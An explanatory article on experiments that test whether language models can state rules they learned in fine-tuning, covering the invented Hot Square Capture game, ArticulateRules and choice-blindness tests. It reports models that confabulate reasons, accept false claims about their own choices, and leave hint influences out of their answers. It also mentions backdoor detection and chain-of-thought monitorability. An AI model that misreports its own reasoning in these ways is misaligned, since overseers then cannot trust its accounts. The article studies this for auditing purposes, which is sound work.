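# Testing whether language models can say what they have learned, and choosing the control tasks

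## What the test asks and how it is built

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It gets its abilities from training on data, and it can learn a task even when nobody has stated the rule behind it. Researchers have a fairly standard way of testing whether it can also verbalize that rule, meaning state it in words when asked. They train a model on a task whose rule appears nowhere in the training text, check that the model now does the task well, and then ask it to describe the rule or its own method.

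### Why researchers ask

People learn about one another's motives largely by asking. Researchers who study language models have mostly either observed a model's outputs over many inputs or opened up the network to try to work out what its parts compute. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) propose "just asking" as a third approach, and argue that reliable answers would help people control models, prevent bias and decide when to trust an output. For example, if a model that ranks loan applicants has learned to prefer certain postcodes, getting a truthful answer to a direct question would take far less work than a statistical study of its decisions.

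The need is greatest after fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a narrow set of examples and can produce habits that nobody intended. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introspection Adapters* that auditing would be far easier if models could describe such habits, but they add that current models' reports are often unreliable. Agarwal (2026) argues in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* that when a model obeys a restriction but cannot name it, a good score for behavior does not show whether an operator can learn the model's policies by asking.

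*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training data contain many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model may produce a fluent self-description that has no connection with what happens inside it. Planting a rule in the model avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the correct answer. If the rule is harmless, nothing in the training rewards hiding it either. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a set of experiments from February 2026, therefore places this kind of work in the "easy problem" of auditing, which assumes that the model is not scheming against the people who question it.

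### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the single forward pass

Language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages, two of which matter here. In pretraining, which uses the most data and computing power, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, many of them from the internet. A model gets its general knowledge in this stage, including common rules such as alphabetical order.

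Fine-tuning comes afterwards and takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the answer the trainer wants, and the weights shift until the model's outputs resemble those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs without being given answers, a scoring rule rewards some and penalizes others, and the weights shift to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

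Agarwal used supervised learning and reinforcement learning separately to teach one hidden rule to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The rule banned five ingredients from recipes: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. For the supervised version, the untrained model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a find-and-replace program swapped each banned ingredient for a fixed substitute. Agarwal trained the model on the edited recipes. For the reinforcement version, the model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes, and each recipe's score was the share of the five ingredients it left out. To test the rule, Agarwal asked for the ingredients of 100 dishes not used in training. The share of lists that avoided all five ingredients rose from 4 percent before training to about 90 percent after it with either method.

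A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each run of the network that yields the next token is called a forward pass. Many recent systems write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Experimenters who study verbalization often train the model to answer without these steps, because a model that writes out its method with every answer has already stated the rule. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives an example of answering without them. When asked which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and told to answer immediately, a model can reply "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, without showing this step in its output.

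Models differ in how much reasoning they can do in one pass. According to research reviewed in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), recent frontier models can increasingly answer multi-step factual questions of this kind in a single pass, though standard models still have to write out their reasoning for complex tasks. Tests that rely on a single pass therefore use fairly small tasks.

### Three steps, on one invented rule

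Suppose we label every three-digit number "mip" if its last digit is larger than its first, and "tog" otherwise. Then 274 is a mip, while 831 and 565 are togs.

The experimenter begins by fine-tuning a model on six hundred of the nine hundred three-digit numbers, each with its label and nothing else. To avoid giving the rule away, the text never mentions digits or comparisons, and the labels are nonsense, since "rising" and "falling" would partly reveal it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) prepared training data this way for 19 arithmetic functions such as x + 14. Each function had a random six-letter name, and the basic training document was a few lines of Python code showing what one function returned for one integer between −99 and 98. The training data for the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, contained no questions about what any function computes.

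The model is then tested on the remaining three hundred numbers. Accuracy alone can mislead, because 60 percent of all three-digit numbers are togs, so a model that always answered "tog" would be right 60 percent of the time. A model that looked only at the first digit, answering "mip" for 4 or below and "tog" otherwise, would reach 73 percent. Numbers such as 719 and 341 help detect this shortcut because it gets both wrong.

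In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) altered inputs in 15 ways to distinguish the intended rule from similar ones. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", an input containing "DOG" is needed to show whether capitals matter. They asked a fine-tuned GPT-3 to describe only the ten of their 29 rules on which it scored above 90 percent with both ordinary and altered inputs. They acknowledge that a model could still be following a different rule that gives the same answers on every input they tried. But the check removes the most common ambiguity, which is that a wrong description might mean only that the model never learned the task.

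The verbal question comes last, in a new conversation. The context window, the text a model can draw on when it answers, then contains only a question such as "You label three-digit numbers mip or tog. What decides the label?", with no labelled numbers and none of the model's earlier answers. A correct reply says that the label depends on how the last digit compares with the first, so "even numbers are mips" would be wrong. The conversation has to be new because a model that had just labelled 274, 719 and 831 could work out a candidate rule on the spot from those labels, as could anyone else who read them.

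Plunkett and colleagues applied the same three steps to preferences. They took 100 characters, each facing one type of decision (Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo), and gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100 that set how much attributes such as ceiling height or floor area counted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices per character, and the weights never appeared in the data. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these reports correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the reports were compared with the weights in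 use, a model that learned the task imperfectly could still score well by accurately describing what it had learned.

Scoring the task separately from the description matters because a model can learn to do the task before it can describe what it has learned. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, and compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. The earlier version's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. For the later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. An experimenter who stopped training as soon as the model could do the task would have recorded a failure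 to verbalize that more of the same training would have reversed.

### Why the examples must be out of sight

Related research also asks models to state hidden rules, but leaves the examples in the prompt. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) traces part of this research to a 2023 method called instruction induction, in which a model reads some input–output pairs and writes the instruction that would produce them. For the invented rule, this would mean pasting forty labelled numbers into the conversation and asking what decides the label. The model needs no training on mips and togs, and any other reader could work from the same evidence. Evans calls this in-context reasoning, as opposed to out-of-context reasoning, where the evidence appeared only in training and whatever the model learned from it is stored in the weights.

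The in-prompt version of the test is itself hard for models. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) placed models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in a text adventure where the weapon that defeats a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. The prompt contained accounts of earlier adventures that together were enough to determine the rule, mixed with irrelevant ones. Human participants beat the strongest model by 30 percent on average at stating the rule, and by 13 percent on a measure of efficiency in solving the task. These results are the more current evidence on rule-finding, but they do not show whether a model can describe what it learned in training, because the evidence for the rule was in the prompt.

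Some experiments mix the two designs. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their classification rules, but the questions asking what the rule was also included labelled examples, so a correct answer could have come from those examples instead of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still got none of 200 free-form descriptions right. GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned but had the examples in its prompt, averaged 72 percent on the three rules it applied best.

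Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 training documents in the prompt, and it did worse on all five of their tasks than after fine-tuning. They infer that the fine-tuned model probably learned the hidden structure during training, rather than recalling its training examples and working out the structure when questioned. The comparison favors fine-tuning, because they chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and did not let the model reason in writing about the examples. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat scores from prompting and fine-tuning as interchangeable.

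### Control task, baseline and novel task

A model could describe the mip rule poorly for several reasons, or describe it well by a lucky guess. Experimenters have different methods for dealing with these two problems.

A control task checks whether the test itself works. For example, researchers might train a second copy of the model on a rule that is easy to state, such as "even numbers are mips and odd numbers are togs", and ask it the same question. If this copy also fails to state its rule, the setup may be at fault. The question may be unclear, the grading may be too strict, or the narrow training may have damaged the model's ability to answer in sentences.

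A baseline is the score a model can reach on the verbal question without having learned the thing in question. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model before any fine-tuning and count how often it states the right rule anyway, which is its guess rate. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the untrained models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini, so guessing explains very little of the 0.54 and 0.50 after training. In Agarwal's recipe experiment, Llama 3.1 8B named on average 0.48 of the five ingredients as ones it would avoid before it had learned any ban. That figure fell to 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Because 0.16 is below the baseline, it isn't a sign of even slight self-knowledge.

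The test depends on a novel task, one whose rule or particular values the model cannot have seen in pretraining. The form of the rule can be ordinary. Any model trained on internet text is familiar with weighing the features of a condo, but Macbeth's weights came from a random draw that was as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones, so the model cannot infer them from common sense.

Published work does not distinguish these terms. Agarwal uses "positive control" for an extra training condition that added 20 question-and-answer examples naming the banned ingredients to the recipes, to test whether the model had merely lacked practice in describing itself. Reporting did not recover. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes the easiest of its tasks, putting numbers in increasing order, as "a control or baseline". One task can hardly serve as both, because a control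 needs a rule that the model can easily put into words, and an untrained model is likely to name such a rule anyway. A baseline has to measure how often the untrained model does this.

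## An experiment with four tasks of rising difficulty

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, which a team including Emil Ryd published in February 2026, used four tasks. The easiest was sorting. The others were a lookup in two tables with an unstated subtraction, a small board game that the team invented, and chess puzzles. The team trained two models to do these tasks without writing out their reasoning, then asked them to justify their answers and, for every task except chess, to explain the rules.

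The team wanted to know whether a model could describe a whole computation, with its steps in order. Earlier results gave some grounds for optimism, though each involved reporting a single fact about the model, such as the weight it gives one feature. Models had identified whether training had planted a backdoor in them (a hidden trigger that changes their behavior). They could probably also notice when researchers added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the network's internal activity. Models trained to estimate house prices had reported how heavily they weighed different features.

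Ryd's team compares its work to well-known experiments on Othello, in which researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves from the board game, then looked inside it for a representation of the board. The team tried to get at the same kind of knowledge by asking the model for it.

### The four tasks

In Increased Sort, the model gets a list of four to eight different whole numbers between 1 and 100 and must output them in increasing order. Given 42, 7, 88 and 19, it should answer 7, 19, 42, 88. The answer takes several forward passes, one for each token, but the model writes no intermediate steps. The team wanted an easy case, and this rule very likely appeared in the models' pretraining data. A model that cannot verbalize this rule is unlikely to verbalize a more complex one.

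Subtracted Table Lookup starts with two tables in the system prompt, the text that comes before a user's first message. Table 1 pairs Greek letters with whole numbers, and Table 2 pairs whole numbers with colors. The user names two letters, and the model has to answer with a color.

Suppose Table 1 gives alpha as 2, beta as 11, gamma as 7 and delta as 14, while Table 2 has green beside 4, red beside 5, blue beside 9 and purple beside 18. The user names beta and gamma. The model has to find 11 and 7 in Table 1, subtract the smaller from the larger to get 4, and look up 4 in Table 2 to reach the correct answer, green. If it added the two numbers instead, it would get 18 and answer purple. The instructions don't mention subtraction, so the model can learn that step only from the training examples.

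Every example has freshly drawn tables. In the next one, beta might be 5 and gamma 20, so the same two letters would lead to 15 and probably to a different color. A model that had memorized "beta and gamma give green" would then fail.

The team designed this task so that a model could hardly keep producing the right color on new tables without computing the difference between the two numbers. If a model gets the colors right but leaves the difference out of its explanation, it has probably failed to describe something it computes. With a looser task, it might have found another way to the answer. An experimenter can also check the explanation against three intermediate values, which in this example are 11, 7 and 4.

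The team invented Hot Square Capture, so it could not have been in the models' training data. Each player has one piece on a board with four columns (a to d) and four rows (1 to 4). White starts on a1 and Black on d4. A piece moves exactly one square along a row or column, and a player wins by capturing the other piece.

The unusual rule is that a piece can capture only when it moves from a "hot" square. A square is hot when its column number (a = 1 through d = 4) and row number add up to an even number. The hot squares are a1, a3, b2, b4, c1, c3, d2 and d4, which form a checkerboard pattern. If White is on b2 and Black is on b3, White can capture and win on its turn, because 2 + 2 is even. If it is Black's turn, Black cannot capture, because 2 + 3 is odd, and has to move somewhere else.

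The game is small enough to solve completely. The two pieces can be arranged in 240 ways (16 squares for one and 15 for the other), and either player may move next, which makes 480 positions. The team found the best moves in all of them with minimax, a method that looks ahead and assumes both players choose as well as possible. With best play, 86 percent of the positions are draws.

Most of the remaining positions are simple. In 48 of them, the player to move can capture immediately. Another 20 depend on a trap in the a1 or d4 corner. For example, a piece on a1 that faces an enemy on b2 can move only to a2 or b1, and the enemy can capture it on either square.

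These draws make a high score on the game harder to interpret. In about two thirds of the 480 positions, every legal move keeps the draw. If the scoring accepts any such move, a model that knows only how the pieces move could get those positions right. The positions that test the capture rule are those where a capture is available or a careless move allows one.

The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its collection. Each puzzle has a position and a known best continuation, and the team trained the models to output only the first move of that continuation. The models receive the position in FEN, a notation that describes a chessboard in a single line of letters and digits. Puzzles are easy to score because, according to Lichess, any move other than the listed one would considerably worsen the player's position. The exception is checkmate in one move, where several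 moves may be correct.

In one of these puzzles, White's bishop on e1 stands between White's rook on f1 and a black rook on d1. The solution starts with the bishop moving to a5, checking the black king on c7 and opening the white rook's path to d1. Black has to respond to the check, and White can then take the rook. The model would answer with only the bishop move. A good justification would mention both the check and the attack on the rook.

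The team describes chess as a complex task on which the models have some prior knowledge, and Hot Square Capture, a much smaller invented game, as a medium one on which they have none. Difficulty and novelty therefore do not rise together across the four tasks, since chess is the hardest and people have written about it for centuries.

### The models and their training

One of the two models was Llama 3.1 8B, which Agarwal also used for the recipe experiment. The other was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts). It uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token, because its "mixture-of-experts" design sends each token through only some parts of the network. Llama 3.1 8B uses all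 of its roughly 8 billion parameters for every token.

A reader objected that the models were small and had no training in reasoning, and suspected that reasoning models might do much better. Ryd agreed that training more models would be good, but pointed out that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, meaning its developer trained it to work through problems in writing before answering. Both models are still small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the results cover only those two.

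The team used supervised fine-tuning for the main experiment. They worded the prompt in ten ways for every task except chess, so that what the model learned would not depend too heavily on one wording.

The team mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the training so that the models could still answer questions in sentences. This only partly worked, because after long training on chess, a model tended to answer questions about chess with a move. Without the ordinary examples, the models completely lost the ability to explain chess moves coherently.

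### Three scores

The team tracked three scores during training. The first, task accuracy, measured how often the model answered correctly when given a list, a pair of letters or a board position, as in training. This score should approach 100 percent if training succeeds. For the lookup task, the team used a different kind of table from those in training, to check that the model had learned the general method. For chess, they tested only the 100 easiest puzzles, because a good score on harder ones would have required more training.

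The second score, "reasoning quality", rates the model's justifications. After the model answered, the team asked it in the same conversation to justify its move and explain how the move changed the board. A second language model, called a judge model, then scored the reply. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and it was given the rules of the task.

For the third score, "rules correctness", the team asked the model in a separate conversation to explain the rules of the task. The same judge compared the reply with the real rules. In Hot Square Capture, "I captured from b2, which is a hot square" would justify one move, whereas "a piece can capture only when it moves from a hot square" would state the rule. A model might do one but not the other, so it helps to score them separately.

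The team asked no rules question about chess. The models could have recited the rules before the experiment began, so a correct answer would not have shown what they learned in training. Training taught them to find strong moves, which no short rule covers, so the justifications are the only verbal evidence for chess.

The judge could compare a reply only with the rules and the position, because nobody had a record of the steps inside the network. The team calls an explanation correct when it matches reasoning they are sufficiently confident the model carries out. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about that reasoning, and say they tried to build tasks where such a mistake was very unlikely.

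### Answers improved while explanations did not

Supervised fine-tuning raised task accuracy on all four tasks. It did not improve the justifications or the descriptions of the rules for Hot Square Capture, or the justifications for chess. This was true of both Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

The models usually made up reasons for their moves rather than replying that they could not explain them. According to one explanation of Hot Square Capture, a move's validity depended partly on whether a square between the two pieces was hot. In the real game, hot squares matter only for captures, and only the capturing piece's starting square counts. The two pieces in a capture are always next to each other, so there is no square between them. The explanation's mention of hot squares is weak evidence of learning, since the phrase is in the game's name.

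In chess, gpt-oss-20b's explanations became harder to follow as training went on. Llama's were partly readable but made up, and they referred to pieces only by their squares, such as "a1" or "c2", and not as knights or queens, probably because the training answers used the same notation. The team suspects that Llama could still identify the piece on each square, since it would otherwise struggle to choose correct moves, and argues that it should therefore have been able to name the pieces.

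Sorting went better. Both models could justify their sorted lists and explain the sorting rule, though not reliably. Sometimes a model gave the main criterion as "lexicographical order", with elements sorted by length and then alphabetically. For whole numbers from 1 to 100, this rule gives exactly the right order, though it sounds wrong as a description of sorting numbers. The numbers 7 and 9 come before 42 because they have fewer digits, 42 comes before 88 because 4 comes before 8, and 100 comes last. A judge that checks for "increasing order" could mark the description wrong even though it predicts every answer in the task.

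The models scored consistently high when justifying their sorted lists, but the team advises caution about these scores. Each list was still in the conversation when the follow-up question came, so the model could easily come up with a reason after the fact. The models described the rule in a separate conversation, which avoids this problem, but they may have guessed the rule because it was so obvious.

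The team concludes that, in general, models trained to solve tasks in a single forward pass cannot give a correct reason for what they do. The support for this comes mainly from two games, Hot Square Capture and chess. In discussing the results, the team does not report how well the models explained Subtracted Table Lookup, the task with the clearest hidden step.

### Letting the model reason in writing

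The models may have failed because they had no practice putting the task into words. During supervised training they saw only inputs and answers, and nothing encouraged them to write about hot squares. To see whether practice would help, the team trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time with reinforcement learning. Each model could write any reasoning before giving its move in a marked box, and the team extracted the move from the box.

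The team trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model's writing close to the original model's. The team left this penalty out, so the written reasoning could change in any way that did not make the moves worse.

Both models learned to play the game, but neither learned to state the correct rules or give correct reasons for its moves. What they wrote about the rules before moving was incoherent or unreadable. The team had expected the models to develop clear reasoning as they learned to play, and clear explanations to follow from that reasoning.

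When asked for the rules of Hot Square Capture before training, both models correctly answered that they did not know them. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B described the wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b still answered that it did not know them. For an auditor, the second answer is less misleading than a confident wrong one, but it gives no information about how the model plays.

The team suggests that the models' knowledge of the game may have been very narrow, so that they could use it when given a position to play but not when the question took a slightly different form. A reader who commented on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* offered a simpler explanation: the reward depended on the moves. Writing "I know the rules" would not have earned a higher reward, so the reward did not encourage such sentences or discourage the models from denying that they knew the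 rules. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Agarwal's recipe experiment with the same Llama model ended similarly under both kinds of training. Evidently, a model can write out its reasoning and perform well without that reasoning giving a usable description of the task.

### A proposal for training better explanations

The team also proposed a way to teach models to explain themselves, but did not try it. They would start with a model that had learned to output chess moves but explained them badly, then train it to write explanations that a judge model rated as sensible. The judge would check each explanation against the board, for instance whether the bishop gives check from a5. This would make it harder for the model to earn a reward with an explanation that only sounds right.

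Such an explanation could be correct about the board without being the reason the model chose the move. The team would therefore test the trained model on quite different tasks, in which it must report on its own internal workings. If it improved there too, that would suggest that the training had taught it something about describing itself and not just about chess commentary.

Readers proposed other approaches. One had found that researchers could get a rule into words by repeatedly revising a system prompt until a model did the task better with it. Ryd replied that this extracts the reasoning without checking whether the model can describe its own processes. Ryd was more interested in asking the trained model to write a set of rules, then testing whether an untrained copy could do the task with them. The trained model could not just pass on the answers, because the same rules would have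 to work for every question. But Ryd warned that the training might be hard to start if the model began with no ability to verbalize what it had learned.

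## What counts as a correct description

In the experiment by Ryd's team, a judge model checked the trained models' written rules against the official ones. Ryd's proposed follow-up would instead give a model's written rules to an untrained copy and test whether the copy could do the task. The same description could pass one check and fail the other, so an experimenter has to decide in advance what the model should describe and how to judge its description.

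### Rule, procedure, justification and unprompted mention

In the invented task, a three-digit number is a mip if its last digit is larger than its first. An experimenter could want four different things from a model that has learned this task.

The rule is the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A model states it by replying that a mip's last digit is larger than its first. The procedure is the series of steps the model takes to reach a label. It might compare the first and last digits, or it might have stored an answer for each of the 90 possible pairs. Both procedures label every number correctly, so a model could state the rule perfectly and still give a false account of its procedure.

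A justification gives the reason for one answer, such as "719 is a mip because 9 is larger than 7". It may reveal little about the rule. "Because it ends in 9" would also sound reasonable, since most numbers that end in 9 are mips, but it can't be the rule because 919 is a tog.

Unprompted mention can occur when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the model writes "9 against 7, so mip", it has mentioned what decided the label without being asked. Researchers usually study this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it.

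A model's reasoning can mention an influence that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88 percent of these cases, but the answer shown to the user did so in only 33 percent. Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which text inserted into models' reasoning reliably changed their answers, but the models rarely acknowledged its influence when questioned.

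The amount a model writes can also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests of gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the model Ryd's team used, at three levels of reasoning effort. The model followed cues about equally often at each level. When the user stated a preference openly, the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue in 15 percent of cue-following answers at low effort and 82 percent at high effort. Part of this rise may be because longer reasoning gives a judge more text in which to find an acknowledgment. The acknowledgment rate changed little in some other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro.

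Models may also write down more than they need to. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), models tended to work through a coded hint in writing even when they could have decoded it without writing out the steps. All these rates depend on a model's writing habits, so they are a poor substitute for asking the model directly what rule it has learned.

### Why a justification is weak evidence when the answer is in view

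People can give reasons for choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had rejected. This could lead participants to invent an explanation. Psychologists call this choice blindness, though the name may overstate the effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that many participants do notice the false outcome, and notes that someone who notices may not mention it.

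Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model compared two responses to a user and explained which was better. The experimenter then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had called one response "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had chosen this response, it praised the same text as focused and clear.

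Most models did better. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, but they could check their earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a choice in the first turn, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. The rate also rose significantly in three other models, while six of the fifteen still rejected nearly every false claim.

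A model can therefore produce a good justification from the conversation alone, without any information about how it made its choice. The sorting task has this problem. An experimenter could check for it with Wu's swap, replacing the model's move with a different legal move and asking the model to justify that one. If the model justifies both moves equally well, its justifications are weak evidence of how it chose.

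A bad justification is more informative. In Hot Square Capture, the models gave reasons that broke the rules of the game, even though they had their own move in view, which should have made the question easier.

### Checking against behavior or inside the network

To grade a description, an experimenter needs independent evidence of what the model does. Sherburn and colleagues distinguish between behavioral evidence, which is the model's outputs over a wide range of inputs, and internal evidence, which is the network's weights and its activity during the task. They used behavioral evidence, and counted an explanation as faithful if it accurately described what the model did on enough new inputs, including unusual ones.

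However many descriptions a model's behavior rules out, more than one will always remain. Suppose a model answers "True" when a text contains the word "lizard" and makes no errors on any test. It might be following the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" or the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a word that Sherburn and colleagues made up. The two rules differ only on texts that contain "zyrpluk", and no ordinary test includes one. The experimenter could add such a text, but another invented word would create the same problem.

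Few people would take the zyrpluk rule seriously, because nothing in a model's training would make it likely. Sherburn and colleagues rely on this kind of judgment when they argue that if a simple English sentence predicts a model's behavior on a wide range of inputs, we can reasonably expect the model to be able to produce that sentence.

Less exotic rival descriptions cause real problems. To estimate how the model would handle alterations that nobody had thought of, GPT-3 was trained on all but one kind of altered input and tested on the missing kind. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent on only three of ten rules when the missing kind was formatting marks around a word, as in "\*dog\*". It exceeded 90 percent on six rules when the missing kind was extra spaces inside words, and on all ten when it was an inserted command to label the text "True". For the rule "contains the word W", where W is a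 particular word, accuracy on the formatted inputs was 70 percent, so the sentence a person would have written was only an approximate description of what the model did at that point in training.

Some tasks are small enough to test completely. There are only 900 three-digit numbers and 480 positions in Hot Square Capture, so an experimenter could record the model's output for every one. That would rule out every rival description that gives a different answer for any of them. Several procedures could still produce the same answers, and to find out which one the model used, the experimenter would have to examine its internal computation.

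*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used such an inspection to test whether models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. It compared the network's average internal activity before the reasoning began in cases that led to different answers, and found that the difference could predict which answer was coming. A pattern can predict an answer without helping to produce it, so the paper also pushed the activity toward the other answer, which caused the model to change its answer. When pushed toward a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts in its written reasoning to support it.

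The same approach would work for Subtracted Table Lookup. In the earlier example, the two numbers were 11 and 7, their difference was 4, and the correct color was green. Researchers could look for the difference inside the network and change it from 4 to 9. If the answer changed from green to blue, the color next to 9, they would have good evidence that the model computes the difference and uses it. They could then fairly mark a description of the procedure wrong if it left out the difference.

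Inspection has its own uncertainties, however, because it yields patterns of numbers that people have to interpret. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* argues against two other interpretations of the pattern it found, and calls its own only plausible.

### ArticulateRules

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans built ArticulateRules, the first large set of tests for this purpose, and finished most of the work by June 2023. The models they tested are now old, but the results show how much a score depends on the form of the question.

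Each input is a string of five words or digits, and each label is "True" or "False". The 29 rule templates range from "contains a digit" to "starts with the word W or repeats the word W′ but not both". A program fills in the words, so one template can generate many rules. The model either chooses between two descriptions of a rule, only one of which fits the examples, or writes its own.

Given labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 (2020) correctly described the three templates it applied best only 7 percent of the time. GPT-4 (2023) did so 72 percent of the time, but its three best templates may have been different, so the comparison is rough. When GPT-4 only had to choose between two descriptions, it was right every time.

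After the fine-tuned GPT-3 failed to describe any of the ten templates it had learned, Sherburn and colleagues trained it further on 500 examples of correct explanations. They always left out the template they were about to test, so the model had to generalize to a rule whose explanation it had not seen. They did the same for the two-choice questions, leaving out two templates at a time.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50 percent on the two-choice questions and about zero on the written ones. Before this extra training, every score on the written questions was zero.

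| Template | Two choices, before | Two choices, after | Written, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81 | 50 | 40 |
| Contains W and a digit | 68 | 76 | 15 |
| Contains W | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Contains W at least k times | 77 | 97 | 0 |
| Contains W and W′ | 84 | 95 | 0 |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 65 | 86 | 0 |
| Ends with W | 44 | 57 | 0 |
| Starts with W | 32 | 74 | 0 |
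| Does not contain W | 17 | 92 | 0 |
| Does not start with W | 8 | 73 | 0 |

Training on explanations improved GPT-3's ability to recognize correct descriptions much more than its ability to write them. For seven of the ten templates, it still wrote no correct descriptions. Many of the wrong descriptions named the right word but the wrong relation. When the rule was that an input must end with "sharp", the model wrote that the input must contain "sharp" and a noun. When the rule was that an input must not contain "suffix", it wrote that the input did contain "suffix", along with a word starting with "s".

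These near misses suggest that the model could pick out the important word. But they are weak evidence that fine-tuning taught it to report on itself, because the question came with labelled examples in which that word stands out.

### Multiple choice, judges and execution

Two-choice questions are easy to run and need no judge, but the table shows that their results can be hard to interpret. On "does not start with W", GPT-3 was right only 8 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so something was steering the model consistently to the wrong description. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may choose the option that most resembles the inputs, whatever the rule. The same habit could produce a high score on other templates. Even if a model chooses correctly because it has learned the rule, this shows only that it can recognize a correct description. An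 auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned also can't write the options.

Grading free-form answers requires judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 to make this judgment, and its grades matched a person's on about 95 percent of 78 descriptions. An error rate of 5 percent hardly affects a comparison between 7 and 72 percent, but it is as large as the score for "contains W" in the table. The team judged the rate low enough for their experiments. They also read hundreds of answers to catch unexpected but accurate descriptions.

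People disagree about such cases too. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, graded rules that models wrote for visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Four people independently graded the same 192 rules, and pairs of graders agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

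Their grading has a useful third category besides "correct-intended" and "incorrect". A rule is "correct-unintended" if it fits all the examples but is not what the puzzle's designer had in mind. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, breaking ties by the code number of their color. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

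About 27 percent of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. The figure for people is less certain because the team could not classify about a fifth of people's rules. The examples were in the prompt, so these results do not concern knowledge from training, but the third category would be useful there too. In over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid matched the rule it had written. A judge that accepted only the intended rule would reject many descriptions that were probably accurate accounts of what the model had done.

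A third approach tests how well a model can do the task by following the description, instead of comparing sentences. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) asked models to write the instruction that connected five input–output pairs. They then gave each instruction to a second model, without the examples, and had it do the task on 100 new inputs. The instruction's grade, which they call execution accuracy, is the average score of the second model's outputs against the correct ones.

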